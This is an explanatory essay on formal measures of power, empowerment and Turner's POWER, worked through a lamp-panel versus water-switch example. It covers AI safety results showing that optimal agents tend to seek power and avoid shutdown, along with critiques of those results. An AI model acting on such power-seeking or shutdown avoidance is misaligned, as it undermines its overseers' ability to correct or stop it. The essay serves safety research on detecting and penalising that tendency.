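# Bits of control versus the stakes of outcomes in formal measures of power

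## What is a formal measure of power, and where does the disagreement begin?

A formal measure of power gives a number to each situation an agent might be in, with higher numbers where the agent can do more to shape what happens next. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program. Researchers in artificial life, robotics and AI safety have proposed several such measures since 2005, and most belong to one of two families. Information-based measures score how many outcomes the agent can reliably tell apart and bring about. Value-based measures score how well the agent could do across a range of possible goals. The two kinds of score often rise and fall together, but they can rank the same two situations in opposite orders.

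Suppose one person controls ten decorative lamps on the front of a town hall. Each lamp is either on or off, and the operator sets all ten, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. Another person controls a single switch that decides whether the town's water is safe to drink. If we measure power by counting the outcomes each person can choose from, the lamp operator has far more, with 1,024 against two. If we also weight those outcomes by how much they matter to the people who drink the water, the water operator has more.

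### Why AI safety researchers want a number

A formal measure of power is appealing partly because it could warn people when an AI is gaining power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many model environments, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most goals make it optimal for the agent to keep a range of options open. They caution that learned systems are rarely optimal, so the theorem does not prove that a highly capable AI will seek power. People still need to be able to detect any such tendency, and Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, argue that nobody can recognise an AI that is amassing power without some way to measure power. The choice of measure then determines which changes trigger a warning.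 If an AI system that runs the lamp panel gains access to the water switch, its count of outcomes doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, just as it would if an electrician wired in an eleventh lamp.

Designers could also add a penalty to the system's own objective, based on a measure of its power. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot does not plan to use the water there, its designers might prefer that it stay out of the room, because it could so easily do damage. They discuss penalising the robot's empowerment, the best-known information-based measure of power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the intuition behind such a penalty, which is that agents with more control tend to have larger side effects.

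Amodei and his co-authors doubted that the idea would work as it stood, because of an early form of the lamp-and-water problem. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses gives its owner only one bit of empowerment, because the owner can only press it or not. A bystander who writes down everything an agent does gives that agent maximum empowerment, though almost nothing else in the world changes. They conclude that empowerment measures precision of control more than total impact. A crude penalty on empowerment could also backfire, because a robot might smash a vase now to remove its option of breaking it later. Rewarding empowerment instead creates a different problem. According to *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), an agent that maximises its empowerment has a reason to avoid irreversible damage, but also a reason to interfere with its surroundings.

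Turner's proposal replaces the information-based measure with a value-based one. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner describes an agent that pursues its assigned task but is penalized for changing its ability to achieve other goals. In the early experiments, those other goals were randomly generated. In one test, the agent could take a short route that pushed a box irreversibly into a corner or a slightly longer route around the box. The penalty was meant to make the agent prefer the longer route. At the time, Turner had no formal explanation for why preserving the ability to achieve random goals would protect anything people care about, and wrote the paper on power-seeking partly to find one.

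Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors also want to use the measure to track how much control people keep over a shared system, since that control can erode through many small, unremarkable transfers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later that person follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, and no single day brought a noticeable loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and make human power the objective of an AI system. They don't use empowerment as their measure because it has no clear interpretation in terms of the capability to attain goals. In the town, for example, an assistant told to keep the residents' count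 of outcomes high could offer them a bigger lamp panel in exchange for the water switch.

### States, actions and goals

Most of this work uses a standard model of step-by-step choice, the Markov decision process. The *agent* makes the choices, and here it is one of the two operators. A *state* describes everything the model tracks. For the town, a state is a lamp pattern together with the condition of the water, so there are 1,024 × 2 = 2,048 states. An *action* is something the agent can do at a given step, such as choosing a lamp pattern or moving the water switch to "safe". A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and it may involve chance. If the valve sticks one time in twenty, for example, moving the switch to "safe" produces safe water with probability 0.95. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the world got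 there. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every state, such as "keep the water safe whatever the lamps show".

An *outcome* here is a future state of the world, described at whatever level of detail the measure uses. Under one measure, all 1,024 lamp patterns might be different outcomes, while under another they might all be a single outcome, "the lamps look nice".

None of this includes anyone's goals. Turner and his co-authors call a model with only states, actions and transitions a rewardless decision process. Once researchers choose how many steps to look ahead, they can compute an information-based measure from this model alone. A value-based measure also needs at least one *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state and represents one possible goal. For example, a resident's goal might assign 1 to every state with safe water and 0 to every other state. A value-based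 measure also needs a *discount rate*, γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.9 and one step per day, safe water tomorrow is worth 0.9 of safe water today. The *optimal value* of a state is the largest discounted total reward that any policy can achieve from there.

Suppose the water is unsafe today and the switch works reliably from tomorrow. For the resident's goal, the best policy turns the switch to "safe" and leaves it there. This earns 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to an optimal value of 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. The worst policy leaves the water unsafe for good and earns 0.

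### Stakes

From here on, *stakes* means the gap between those two totals, or how much better the best reachable outcome is than the worst, judged by a stated goal or set of goals. For the resident, the stakes of the water switch are 9 − 0 = 9. If the water happens to be safe today, the best total is 10 and the worst is 1, so the stakes are still 9. The operator can't control today's water, which adds the same amount to both totals. The stakes of the lamp panel are zero for the same resident, because no pattern changes the reward.

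Suppose instead that an architect's only goal is to see one particular lamp pattern, with a reward of 1 for each day it shows. If the lamps show a different pattern today, the stakes of the panel are 9 and those of the water switch are zero, even though the wiring and plumbing haven't changed. Stakes are always relative to a goal. The switch seems important and the lamps trivial because of goals that nearly everyone shares, which makes it easy to forget that the judgment depends on a goal at all.

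Comparing stakes across goals raises a further problem. If the architect's goal were written with a reward of 1,000 a day instead of 1, it would rank every policy the same way, but the stakes would be 9,000 instead of 9. Comparing the architect with the resident therefore requires a common scale, which the decision process does not contain. Choosing which goals to include raises a similar problem. A list with one goal for each of the 1,024 lamp patterns and only one for safe water would favour the panel before anyone calculated anything.

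### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The information-based measures take their unit, the *bit*, from communication engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. With logarithms to base 2, a choice among *n* equally likely alternatives carries log₂ *n* bits, so the lamp panel has ten bits and the water switch has one. Shannon chose the logarithm partly because it makes quantities add up as engineers expect. Each extra two-position relay, for example, doubles the number of possible states and adds one bit. The logarithm also reduces the ratio between the panel and the switch from 1,024 to two, counted in states, to ten to one, counted in bits.

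When the alternatives are not equally likely, the number of bits becomes an average. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity *S* is

H(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*),

where the sum runs over its possible values *s* and *p*(*s*) is the probability of each. Lesne, in *Shannon entropy*, glosses it as the average missing information about a random source. If the water operator tosses a fair coin each morning, the residents are missing one bit about their water. If the operator chooses "safe" on 99 days out of 100, they are missing only about 0.08 bits, though a bad day would be exactly as bad.

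*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an agent's action *A* and the state *S* that follows it,

I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*),

the entropy of the state minus the entropy that remains once the action is known. Let the lamp operator pick patterns at random, all equally likely. Someone who cannot see the town hall is missing ten bits about the lamps. A phone call from the operator naming the chosen pattern removes all ten, so the mutual information is ten bits. Then a wire works loose, and one lamp flickers at random whatever the panel's setting. The lamps still have an entropy of ten bits, but the phone call now leaves one bit unresolved, and the mutual information falls to nine. The subtraction strips out what happens by chance and keeps what depends on the operator's choice, which is why it appeals to people who want to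 measure control. It does depend on the operator's habits, since someone who shows the same pattern every night generates no mutual information at all. Empowerment gets round this by taking the largest value that any pattern of use could produce.

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory of information. Messages often refer to things in the world, but he called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since a telephone line has to work for every message a caller might choose and its designers cannot know which one that will be. Warren Weaver wrote in an introduction to the theory that a message heavy with meaning and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. One bit about a lamp likewise counts the same as one bit about the water supply.

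### Where the two families part

The inventors of empowerment saw this indifference as an advantage. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open and hadn't worked out how their lives might go with and without a corkscrew. Salge, Glackin and Polani think this answer reflects a general preference for being prepared, or keeping one's options open. They wanted a measure of preparedness that would apply to any organism or robot without depending on a particular task or a list of goals.

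Value-based measures also have to work when the agent's goals are unknown, but they do so by covering many possible goals. Turner's measure, POWER, averages over a probability distribution of reward functions. Heitzig and Potham's measure adds up a person's chances of attaining each goal on a wide list, and the AI system need not know which goals the person holds. Someone has to supply the distribution or the list. The switch will score higher than the lamps if the goals supplied are mostly about water, but not necessarily if they treat every state of the town alike.

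Oberman compares agents by the set of all futures each can bring about from a given situation. If one agent's set contains another's, the first agent can do at least as well whatever the goal, and no measure that respects this ordering will give it the lower score. Ten working lamps are at least as good as nine. The panel and the switch together are at least as good as the panel alone, though a measure whose goals concern only lamps would score them equally. For Oberman, the disagreement begins when neither set contains the other, as with one person who is wealthy but housebound and another who is poor but mobile. The two operators are such a pair. The lamp operator can reach 1,024 states of the town with the water fixed at safe, while the water operator can reach two with the lamps fixed at dark. The only state both can reach is dark lamps and safe water.

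Oberman argues that a single score for pairs like this needs some additional input, such as a utility function. Value-based measures make that input explicit as a choice of goals, which critics can dispute. Empowerment also weights outcomes, by counting every outcome the agent can reliably distinguish equally, and its ten-to-one score in favor of the lamps depends on that equal weighting.

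## How does empowerment turn control into bits?

Empowerment weights every outcome equally because of the way its inventors defined it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treat an agent's dealings with the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by acting, and the same agent receives it a few steps later through its sensors. Empowerment is the most information that the agent could send itself in this way:

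*E* = max I(*A*; *S*).

Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *S* is what the agent's sensors show after the last of them, and I(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information between the two. The maximum is over all assignments of probabilities to the action sequences. Communication engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*.

A researcher can calculate empowerment without specifying a goal for the agent. The researcher starts from the agent's present situation and lists the possible sequences of *n* actions. For each sequence, the model of the world gives the probability of every sensor reading that might follow. The researcher then adjusts the probabilities of the sequences to maximize the mutual information between the sequences and the sensor readings.

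Because empowerment maximises over the probabilities of the agent's actions, it measures what the agent could do, whatever its habits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent seeking empowerment uses the maximising probabilities only to score a situation and may then behave quite differently.

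Only effects that the agent can perceive add to its empowerment. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), a companion paper by the same three inventors, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to your empowerment. To keep the town example simple, suppose that both operators can see all the lamps and have a reliable test for the water, so they perceive the town's actual state.

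### Counting outcomes in a predictable world

If every action has exactly one result, the calculation reduces to a count. Salge and colleagues give the proof. Anyone who knows the action also knows the result, so the term H(*S* | *A*) in the mutual information is zero and only H(*S*) remains. Entropy is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and the agent can make them equally likely by choosing its actions with suitable probabilities. If there are *N* reachable states, each then has a probability of 1/*N*, and

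*E* = log₂ *N*.

With 1,024 reachable states against two, the panel scores ten bits and the switch one.

The original example of empowerment is an agent on an endless grid that can move to any of the four neighbouring squares or stay put. After one step it could be on any of five squares, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. After two steps it could be on any of 13, which gives 3.70 bits. There are 25 two-step sequences, but many lead to the same square. For example, going left and then right has the same result as staying put twice. Over five steps, 3,125 sequences lead to only 61 squares, and empowerment is 5.93 bits.

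In the town, planning over more days doesn't change the scores if only the final state counts. Over three days the panel still scores ten bits and the switch one, because the settings on the first two days don't affect the final state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that counts the whole path of states and lets the agent react to what it observes along the way. Over three days the lamps then have 1,024³ = 2³⁰ possible histories, or 30 bits, and the water has 2³ = 8, or three bits, so the ratio is still ten to one.

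### Duplicate actions and distinct outcomes

It would be simpler to assume that the agent picks its actions at random and to skip the search for a maximum. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show what goes wrong. Their agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it picks all 100 equally often, the second state turns up one time in a hundred, and the mutual information is only

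−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Yet the agent can always reach whichever of the two states it chooses. If it takes the last action half the time and any of the others the rest of the time, the mutual information rises to one bit, which is the channel capacity with or without the 98 redundant actions.

In less tidy cases, researchers find the best probabilities with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions, compares each action's results with those of the current mixture, and shifts probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the mixture's. When every action has one certain result, we can do this by hand by dividing each action's probability by the current probability of its result, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. In the 100-action example, the last action goes from 0.01 to 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. Each of the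 other 99 goes from 0.01 to 0.01 / 0.99, for a total of 1. After rescaling, each state has a probability of one half, and the algorithm finishes in one round.

That division produces the equal weighting. It raises the probability of any outcome that is currently rare, regardless of what the outcome is, until all outcomes are equally likely.

Klyubin and colleagues group actions that have the same effect into a single "meta-action". Whether two effects are the same depends on the sensor. In a companion paper, they give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. These are one action if the sensor records only which page is showing, but two if it also records which hand moved, even though the reader ends up with the same page. Any difference the agent can detect is enough to make a separate outcome.

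Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of states an agent can bring about. When chance affects the results of actions, this number need not be whole. In one of their small examples, an agent has two actions whose possible results partly overlap, so the effective number is 1.71 rather than 2.

The water switch with the sticky valve is a similar case. If the water is unsafe today, choosing "safe" works 95 percent of the time and choosing "unsafe" works every time, so the channel capacity is about 0.86 bits. The water operator loses only 0.14 bits to the fault, though one in twenty attempts to make the water safe now fails. The lamp operator loses a whole bit when a single lamp stops responding.

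An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows. Suppose a prankster reverses the wiring of the water switch on half of all days, at random. An operator who knows how the switch works today still has one bit, but one who doesn't know has none, because either position gives safe water half the time. More generally, Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment can vanish when an agent cannot tell which situation it is in, even if it would have plenty of control in each situation on its own.

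### Why the worth of an outcome cannot enter

These calculations use no fact about what the outcomes are except whether the agent can tell them apart, and no other such fact could change the results. Suppose we rename the outcomes by any one-to-one rule, so that outcome *s* becomes σ(*s*). An action that led to *s* with probability 0.95 now leads to σ(*s*) with probability 0.95. The entropy H(*S*) is a sum with one term for each outcome, and each term depends only on that outcome's probability, so renaming changes the order of the terms but not their total. The same is true of H(*S* | *A*). For any choice of action probabilities, renaming therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged, so its maximum is unchanged too.

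Empowerment does not depend on how much the outcomes are worth. If each outcome is assigned a value, such as lives saved or money earned, then swapping those values between outcomes or multiplying them all by a million leaves empowerment unchanged, because the values do not appear in the formula. A switch that reliably selects safe or poisoned water gives the same empowerment as one that reliably turns a lamp on or off. Swapping the labels on the water switch, so that "safe" delivers poisoned water, does not change its empowerment either.

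Salge and colleagues use the similar fact that shifting, rotating or rescaling a sensor's continuous readings does not affect the mutual information. A dial that moves a curtain by centimetres therefore has the same empowerment as one that moves a floodgate by metres, as long as people can set both with the same relative precision.

The proof covers renaming outcomes but not merging them. If someone decides in advance that all 1,024 lamp patterns count as one outcome, the panel's score drops from ten bits to zero. A designer can bring in judgments about what outcomes are worth by choosing which outcomes to merge, which sensors to use and how far to look ahead, but those judgments are not part of the formula.

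### One bit for every lamp

Each additional lamp adds one bit, whether it lights a broom cupboard or an operating theatre, as long as the operator can set it independently and perceive the result. A lamp that copies its neighbour adds nothing because it creates no new patterns. Twenty independent lamps therefore score 20 bits, while the water switch scores one, however many people drink the water.

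Klyubin and colleagues found the same effect when they put a box on their grid. Far from the box, the agent's five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits, as before. Near a box it can push, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now finish on the same square with the box in different places. Those 7.79 bits correspond to about 221 combinations of agent and box positions, compared with 61 squares far from the box. The increase disappears if the agent cannot perceive the box. If the box is too heavy to push, empowerment near it falls slightly, to as low as 5.86 bits, because the box blocks some paths. None of these figures depends on what the box contains.

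### The case for leaving goals out

Engineers usually guide an artificial system with a utility function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing, and they have to design or adjust one for each body and task. Empowerment's inventors wondered how nature manages without a designer. Evolution gives feedback mainly through death, which comes too late for the individual to learn from, and a population can try only a small fraction of possible behaviours. The inventors suggested that organisms might benefit from a single built-in guide that works in any body and surroundings.

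Empowerment draws on more specialised guides to behaviour. A bacterium does well to seek sugar, a chimpanzee to seek status and a person to seek money, and in each case success brings more options. Strong players of the board game Othello likewise try to keep many moves available. Empowerment applies one formula to all of these cases. If a robot gains an arm or moves to a different building, its designers can keep the formula but need a new table of probabilities. The calculation is also local, in that the agent needs to know only what its actions could do over the next few steps.

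In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart with a pole hinged on top. A controller could push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and its sensor recorded the pole's angle. At each step it chose the push that led to higher expected empowerment, calculated over the ten pushes after that one. The controller balanced the pole without being given that goal. Once the pole has tipped too far, it falls whatever the controller does, so the controller can bring about more outcomes while the pole is upright.

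Jung and colleagues calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. Empowerment was high in the centre and low in the corners, where the taxi has fewer ways to move. It also rose around the square where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was aboard, around the destination. A programmer would have given the taxi these intermediate goals, but here they came from the transition probabilities alone.

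Empowerment does not favour some goals, such as making the pole fall to the right. Its inventors reply that an upright pole can easily be made to fall to the right, while a fallen pole is much harder to raise. A highly empowered state is therefore a good place to wait for what they call a "suddenly emerging goal". Jung and colleagues compare this to a goalkeeper who naturally stands in the middle of the goal when facing a penalty from an unfamiliar player.

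This is a good argument for flexibility, but the evidence comes mostly from tasks where staying flexible is a large part of succeeding. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment typically works well in control problems about keeping a system "alive" for as long as possible. Salge and colleagues call empowerment's independence from any task "both a blessing and a curse", since an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek a goal that lies in a state with few options.

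The goalkeeper's best position also depends on where the shots are likely to go. If nearly every player shot low to the left, the middle would be the wrong place to stand. Similarly, the lamp panel is the better place to wait for a goal if the goals that might emerge are spread over the lamp patterns, but the switch is better if they are more likely to concern drinking water. Empowerment is calculated without any information about which goals are more likely.

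### Did the inventors offer it as a measure of importance?

The inventors sum up their principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and it applies only when everything else is equal. It favours a panel that controls eleven lamps over an otherwise identical panel that controls ten, but it can't settle a choice between controlling lamps and controlling drinking water, because those differ in more than the number of options. In 2008 they described it as a principle for an organism "in absence of overwhelming imprinted drives", and they expected more specific goals to be added to it or to develop out of it.

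Empowerment ignores what outcomes mean, and its inventors considered this a strength. In the first paper, Klyubin and colleagues say its main advantage is that it "does not depend on the task" or on the meaning of actions and states. In the companion paper, they imagine an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash of light and see it. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash was "useful" in the ordinary sense. They believed empowerment's "greatest power" was that nobody has to "externally assign meaning" to what the agent senses and does.

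*Keep Your Options Open* comes closest to a claim about importance when it remarks that empowerment "identifies only the 'importance' of system states". The inner quotation marks are in the original, and the remark is about which states are good to be in, not which outcomes are worth choosing. An upright pole is important in this sense because of the range of angles the controller can still reach from there. By the same standard, being at the lamp panel is more important than being at the water switch.

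More recent users have kept to this narrow meaning. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, describe empowerment as "task-agnostic control capacity" and divide it by the energy a machine uses, to compare how efficiently machines control their surroundings. They add that such comparisons are meaningful only if researchers fix the level of detail, the noise and the time horizon in advance. The lamp-and-water objection matters little when empowerment is used this way, or as a tie-breaking rule for robots with no more pressing task. It matters much more when someone uses empowerment to decide which of two people, or two AI systems, has more power.

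## Do value-based measures register how much outcomes matter?

Value-based measures can register how much outcomes matter, because a reward function can assign a large number to safe water and a small one to a lamp pattern. Whether they do in practice depends on which reward functions the average includes. POWER, the measure Turner and colleagues proposed, ranks the lamp panel above the water switch under one natural choice of rewards and below it under another.

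To calculate POWER, we need a state *s*, a discount rate γ and a *reward distribution*, which gives a probability to each of the reward functions the agent might have. If *V*(*s*) is the optimal value of the state under a reward function *R*, then

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the agent's current state, because the optimal value includes it but the agent can no longer change it. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The fraction in front converts a total back into a reward per step. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, which is γ / (1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives 1 again. Without this fraction, scores would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

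For the resident who cares only about safe water, the optimal value at γ = 0.9 is 9 if the water is unsafe today and 10 if it is safe. Subtracting today's reward leaves 9 either way. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.1/0.9 or one ninth, gives a POWER of 1 in both cases.

### Treating all outcomes alike

Suppose an agent, like both operators, can move tomorrow to any of *n* outcomes and stay there permanently. For any reward function, the best policy is to move to the outcome with the highest reward and stay. POWER is then the highest reward among the *n* outcomes, averaged over all the reward functions.

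In their worked examples, Turner and colleagues draw the reward of each state independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. The highest of *n* such draws is below *x* only if all of them are, which has probability *x*ⁿ. The average of the highest draw is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − *x*ⁿ) d*x* = 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1).

An agent with one possible outcome scores 1/2. The water operator has two possible outcomes and scores 2/3. The lamp operator has 1,024 and scores higher, at 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999.

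POWER ranks the two situations in the same order as empowerment, and would do so for any pair of this kind. If the rewards for all outcomes come from one distribution, having more outcomes raises the highest reward on average, so POWER rises too. The measures differ only in the size of the panel's lead, which is ten to one in bits and about three to two in POWER. An eleventh lamp would add one bit of empowerment but only about 0.0005 to POWER, because the operator could already find a pattern close to the best imaginable for almost any goal.

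POWER also depends on how soon and how often the agent can have an outcome. Suppose the town's treatment pump must be shut off every second day, so the operator can either leave the water unsafe permanently or make it safe on alternate days. Turner and colleagues give a formula for situations with this structure, and it puts the operator's POWER at (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9. That is between the scores for having no choice and having a free choice.

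### Raising the stakes of the water

The calculation so far treats the difference between two lamp patterns as at least as important, on average, as the difference between safe and poisoned water. We can drop that assumption by giving the lamp patterns a narrower range of rewards. Rewards for the two water outcomes are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but rewards for the lamp patterns are drawn from an interval of width *w* centred on 0.5. When *w* is small, the lamp pattern makes little difference to the reward under most goals.

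The lamp interval starts at 0.5 − *w*/2. On average, the best of 1,024 draws lies 1,024/1,025 of the way up the interval, so the panel's POWER is

0.5 − *w*/2 + *w* × 1,024/1,025 ≈ 0.5 + 0.499*w*.

The switch still scores 2/3, and the panel matches it when *w* is about 0.334. Below that, the switch ranks first. The panel scores 0.750 at *w* = 0.5 and 0.550 at *w* = 0.1. Empowerment is ten bits for the panel and one bit for the switch at every value of *w*.

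Adding lamps can't always restore the panel's lead, because no pattern can be worth more than the top of the interval, 0.5 + *w*/2. If *w* is less than one third, this maximum is below 2/3, so even a panel with a million lamps would rank below the switch.

The threshold is close to one third because two random draws between 0 and 1 differ by one third on average, which makes the water switch's average stakes one third per day. The panel's average stakes are about *w*, since the best and worst of its 1,024 patterns lie near opposite ends of the interval. When rewards are spread symmetrically around their mean, the best outcome is on average as far above the mean as the worst is below it, so POWER exceeds the mean by exactly half the average stakes. In this sense, POWER measures stakes as judged by the goals in the reward distribution.

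The comparison works only because both intervals have the same centre. Oberman objects that POWER confuses control with luck, since a state that brings high rewards whatever the agent does has high POWER even though the agent controls nothing. If every goal gave every lamp pattern a reward of 0.9, the panel would score 0.9, more than the switch, even though the lamp settings would make no difference to anyone. Centring both sets of rewards on 0.5 removes this advantage. If the centres differed, we would have to subtract the average reward from each score before comparing them.

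Someone also has to choose *w*, and nothing in the wiring or the plumbing says what it should be.

### How extreme can a goal be?

The million-lamp panel stays in second place because no reward can exceed the top of its interval. Many familiar distributions have no such limit. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), rewards of any size are possible, though very high ones are rare. Turner and colleagues define POWER only for rewards within fixed bounds, which guarantees that the average exists. With finitely many outcomes, the average also exists for normal rewards, so we can apply the formula to them.

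The table shows the average highest reward for three distributions. The scales differ, so the comparison that matters is along each row.

| Rewards drawn from | Two outcomes | 1,024 outcomes | Gain from an eleventh lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.999 | 0.0005 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.564 | 3.25 | 0.19 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.50 | 7.51 | 0.69 |

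With uniform rewards, an extra lamp soon adds almost nothing to POWER. With normal rewards, each extra lamp still adds something, but a little less than the one before. With exponential rewards, where very high values are more common still, each extra lamp adds nearly the same amount, so POWER rises almost linearly with the number of bits.

If rewards have no upper limit, enough trivial options will outrank a momentous one. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with the same mean for both devices, but with a standard deviation of 1 for the two water outcomes and 0.15 for the lamp patterns. With ten lamps, the panel scores 0.15 × 3.25 ≈ 0.49 and the switch scores 0.56, so the switch ranks first. The panel scores 0.54 with twelve lamps and 0.57 with thirteen, which puts it ahead of the switch. If we cut the lamps' standard deviation to 0.1, the reversal takes 27 lamps, and at 0.01 it takes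 about 2,300. The number grows as the lamps matter less, but it is always finite.

This happens because the average includes goals that people rarely have. Thirteen lamps have 8,192 patterns, and a randomly drawn goal will usually assign at least one of them a far higher reward than the rest. If people cared only about how many lamps were lit, ten lamps would give 11 different rewards rather than 1,024. At a standard deviation of 0.15, the panel's score would then fall from 0.49 to 0.24.

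POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best option. Turner and colleagues point out that under some policy you buy the winning lottery ticket, although it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They suggest a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows how to find. A panel of 2,300 lamps has more than 10⁶⁹² patterns. With a standard deviation of 0.01, an operator who knew only a thousand of them would score about 0.03 under this variant, far below the switch. In both cases, the trivial options score higher than the switch only if we count every possible pattern.

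### "Most reward functions"

The choice of reward distribution can reverse almost any ranking of states by POWER. Turner and colleagues note that if an agent's only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. They wanted a way to say that shutdown still offers less power than staying on, without relying on one particular distribution, so they compared states across all *permutations* of a distribution, which reassign the same rewards among the states. One state has at least as much POWER as another for "most" distributions if, for every starting distribution, at least as many of its permutations favour the first state as favour the second.

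They proved that this holds whenever the first state's options contain a copy of the second's. The proof starts with any permutation under which the state with fewer options scores higher, and swaps that state's outcomes with their copies. The state with more options now has access to those high rewards, plus whatever else it can reach, so it scores higher. This pairs each permutation that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger set, so at least as many permutations favour the larger set.

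Suppose a newcomer to the town has to take one of the two operators' jobs for good. The panel has 1,024 possible outcomes and the switch has two, making 1,026 in all. Any two lamp patterns are a copy of the switch's two outcomes, so the theorem applies. A goal that is only about water could assign 1 to safe water, 0 to unsafe water and 0.5 to every lamp pattern. When we permute these rewards, the better job is always the one that includes the outcome worth 1. That outcome is at the panel in 1,024 cases out of 1,026, so the panel is the better job under 99.8 percent of the permutations of this goal.

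The same thing happens to the distribution that put the switch first. With *w* = 0.1, two of the 1,026 outcomes have rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rest have rewards close to 0.5. There are 525,825 ways to choose which two outcomes get the wide range, and the switch has more POWER than the panel only when the two are safe and unsafe water. The theorem gives that arrangement the same weight as each of the others, in which at least one lamp pattern matters as much as the town's water. Counting permutations equally discards any information about which states matter, leaving only the number of options.

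If all states draw their rewards independently from one distribution, swapping rewards between states leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and Turner and colleagues show that the result then holds for that distribution itself. The panel scored 0.999 in this case. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves related results about randomly generated agents using the same condition, that the probabilities of different utility functions stay the same when outcomes are swapped. The condition fails if goals about drinking water are more common than goals about lamp pattern 713.

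Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They wanted to know what to expect from an AI whose goal is unknown, and treating all states alike may be a reasonable starting point for that. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the result from optimal policies to a wide range of decision-making procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes.

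Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks the argument with an example much like the lamp panel. Suppose we replace an AI's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, each something like counting sheep, that the AI can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of everything the AI could do outside, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If we accept this, we can easily fix the danger by adding a Dreamland. Alternatively, we could reply that a sophisticated AI would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting argument, which was also the reason for expecting the AI to avoid shutdown.

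Thorstad also questions why permutations of an agent's values should be evidence about that agent. Someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her might value the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more permutations that favour crime without making crime any more likely. When used to predict how AI systems will behave, the argument assumes that training instils roughly the intended values, which is disputed. It is stronger as a point about measuring power, because we usually know something about which outcomes matter to people, and counting permutations cannot use that knowledge.

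The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. In his AXRP interview, Turner discussed Pac-Man, in which a ghost can end the game by catching the player. If the final screen shows the board or the score, a player who survives can reach many final screens, and most reward functions favour staying alive. If the screen shows only "game over", there is one final state, and an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward has no general tendency to avoid the ghost. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, found this puzzling, since the danger to the player is the same in both versions. Turner accepted that such an extremely far-sighted agent was a poor model in this case and suggested one that gives later rewards slightly less weight.

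### Turner and colleagues' case against empowerment

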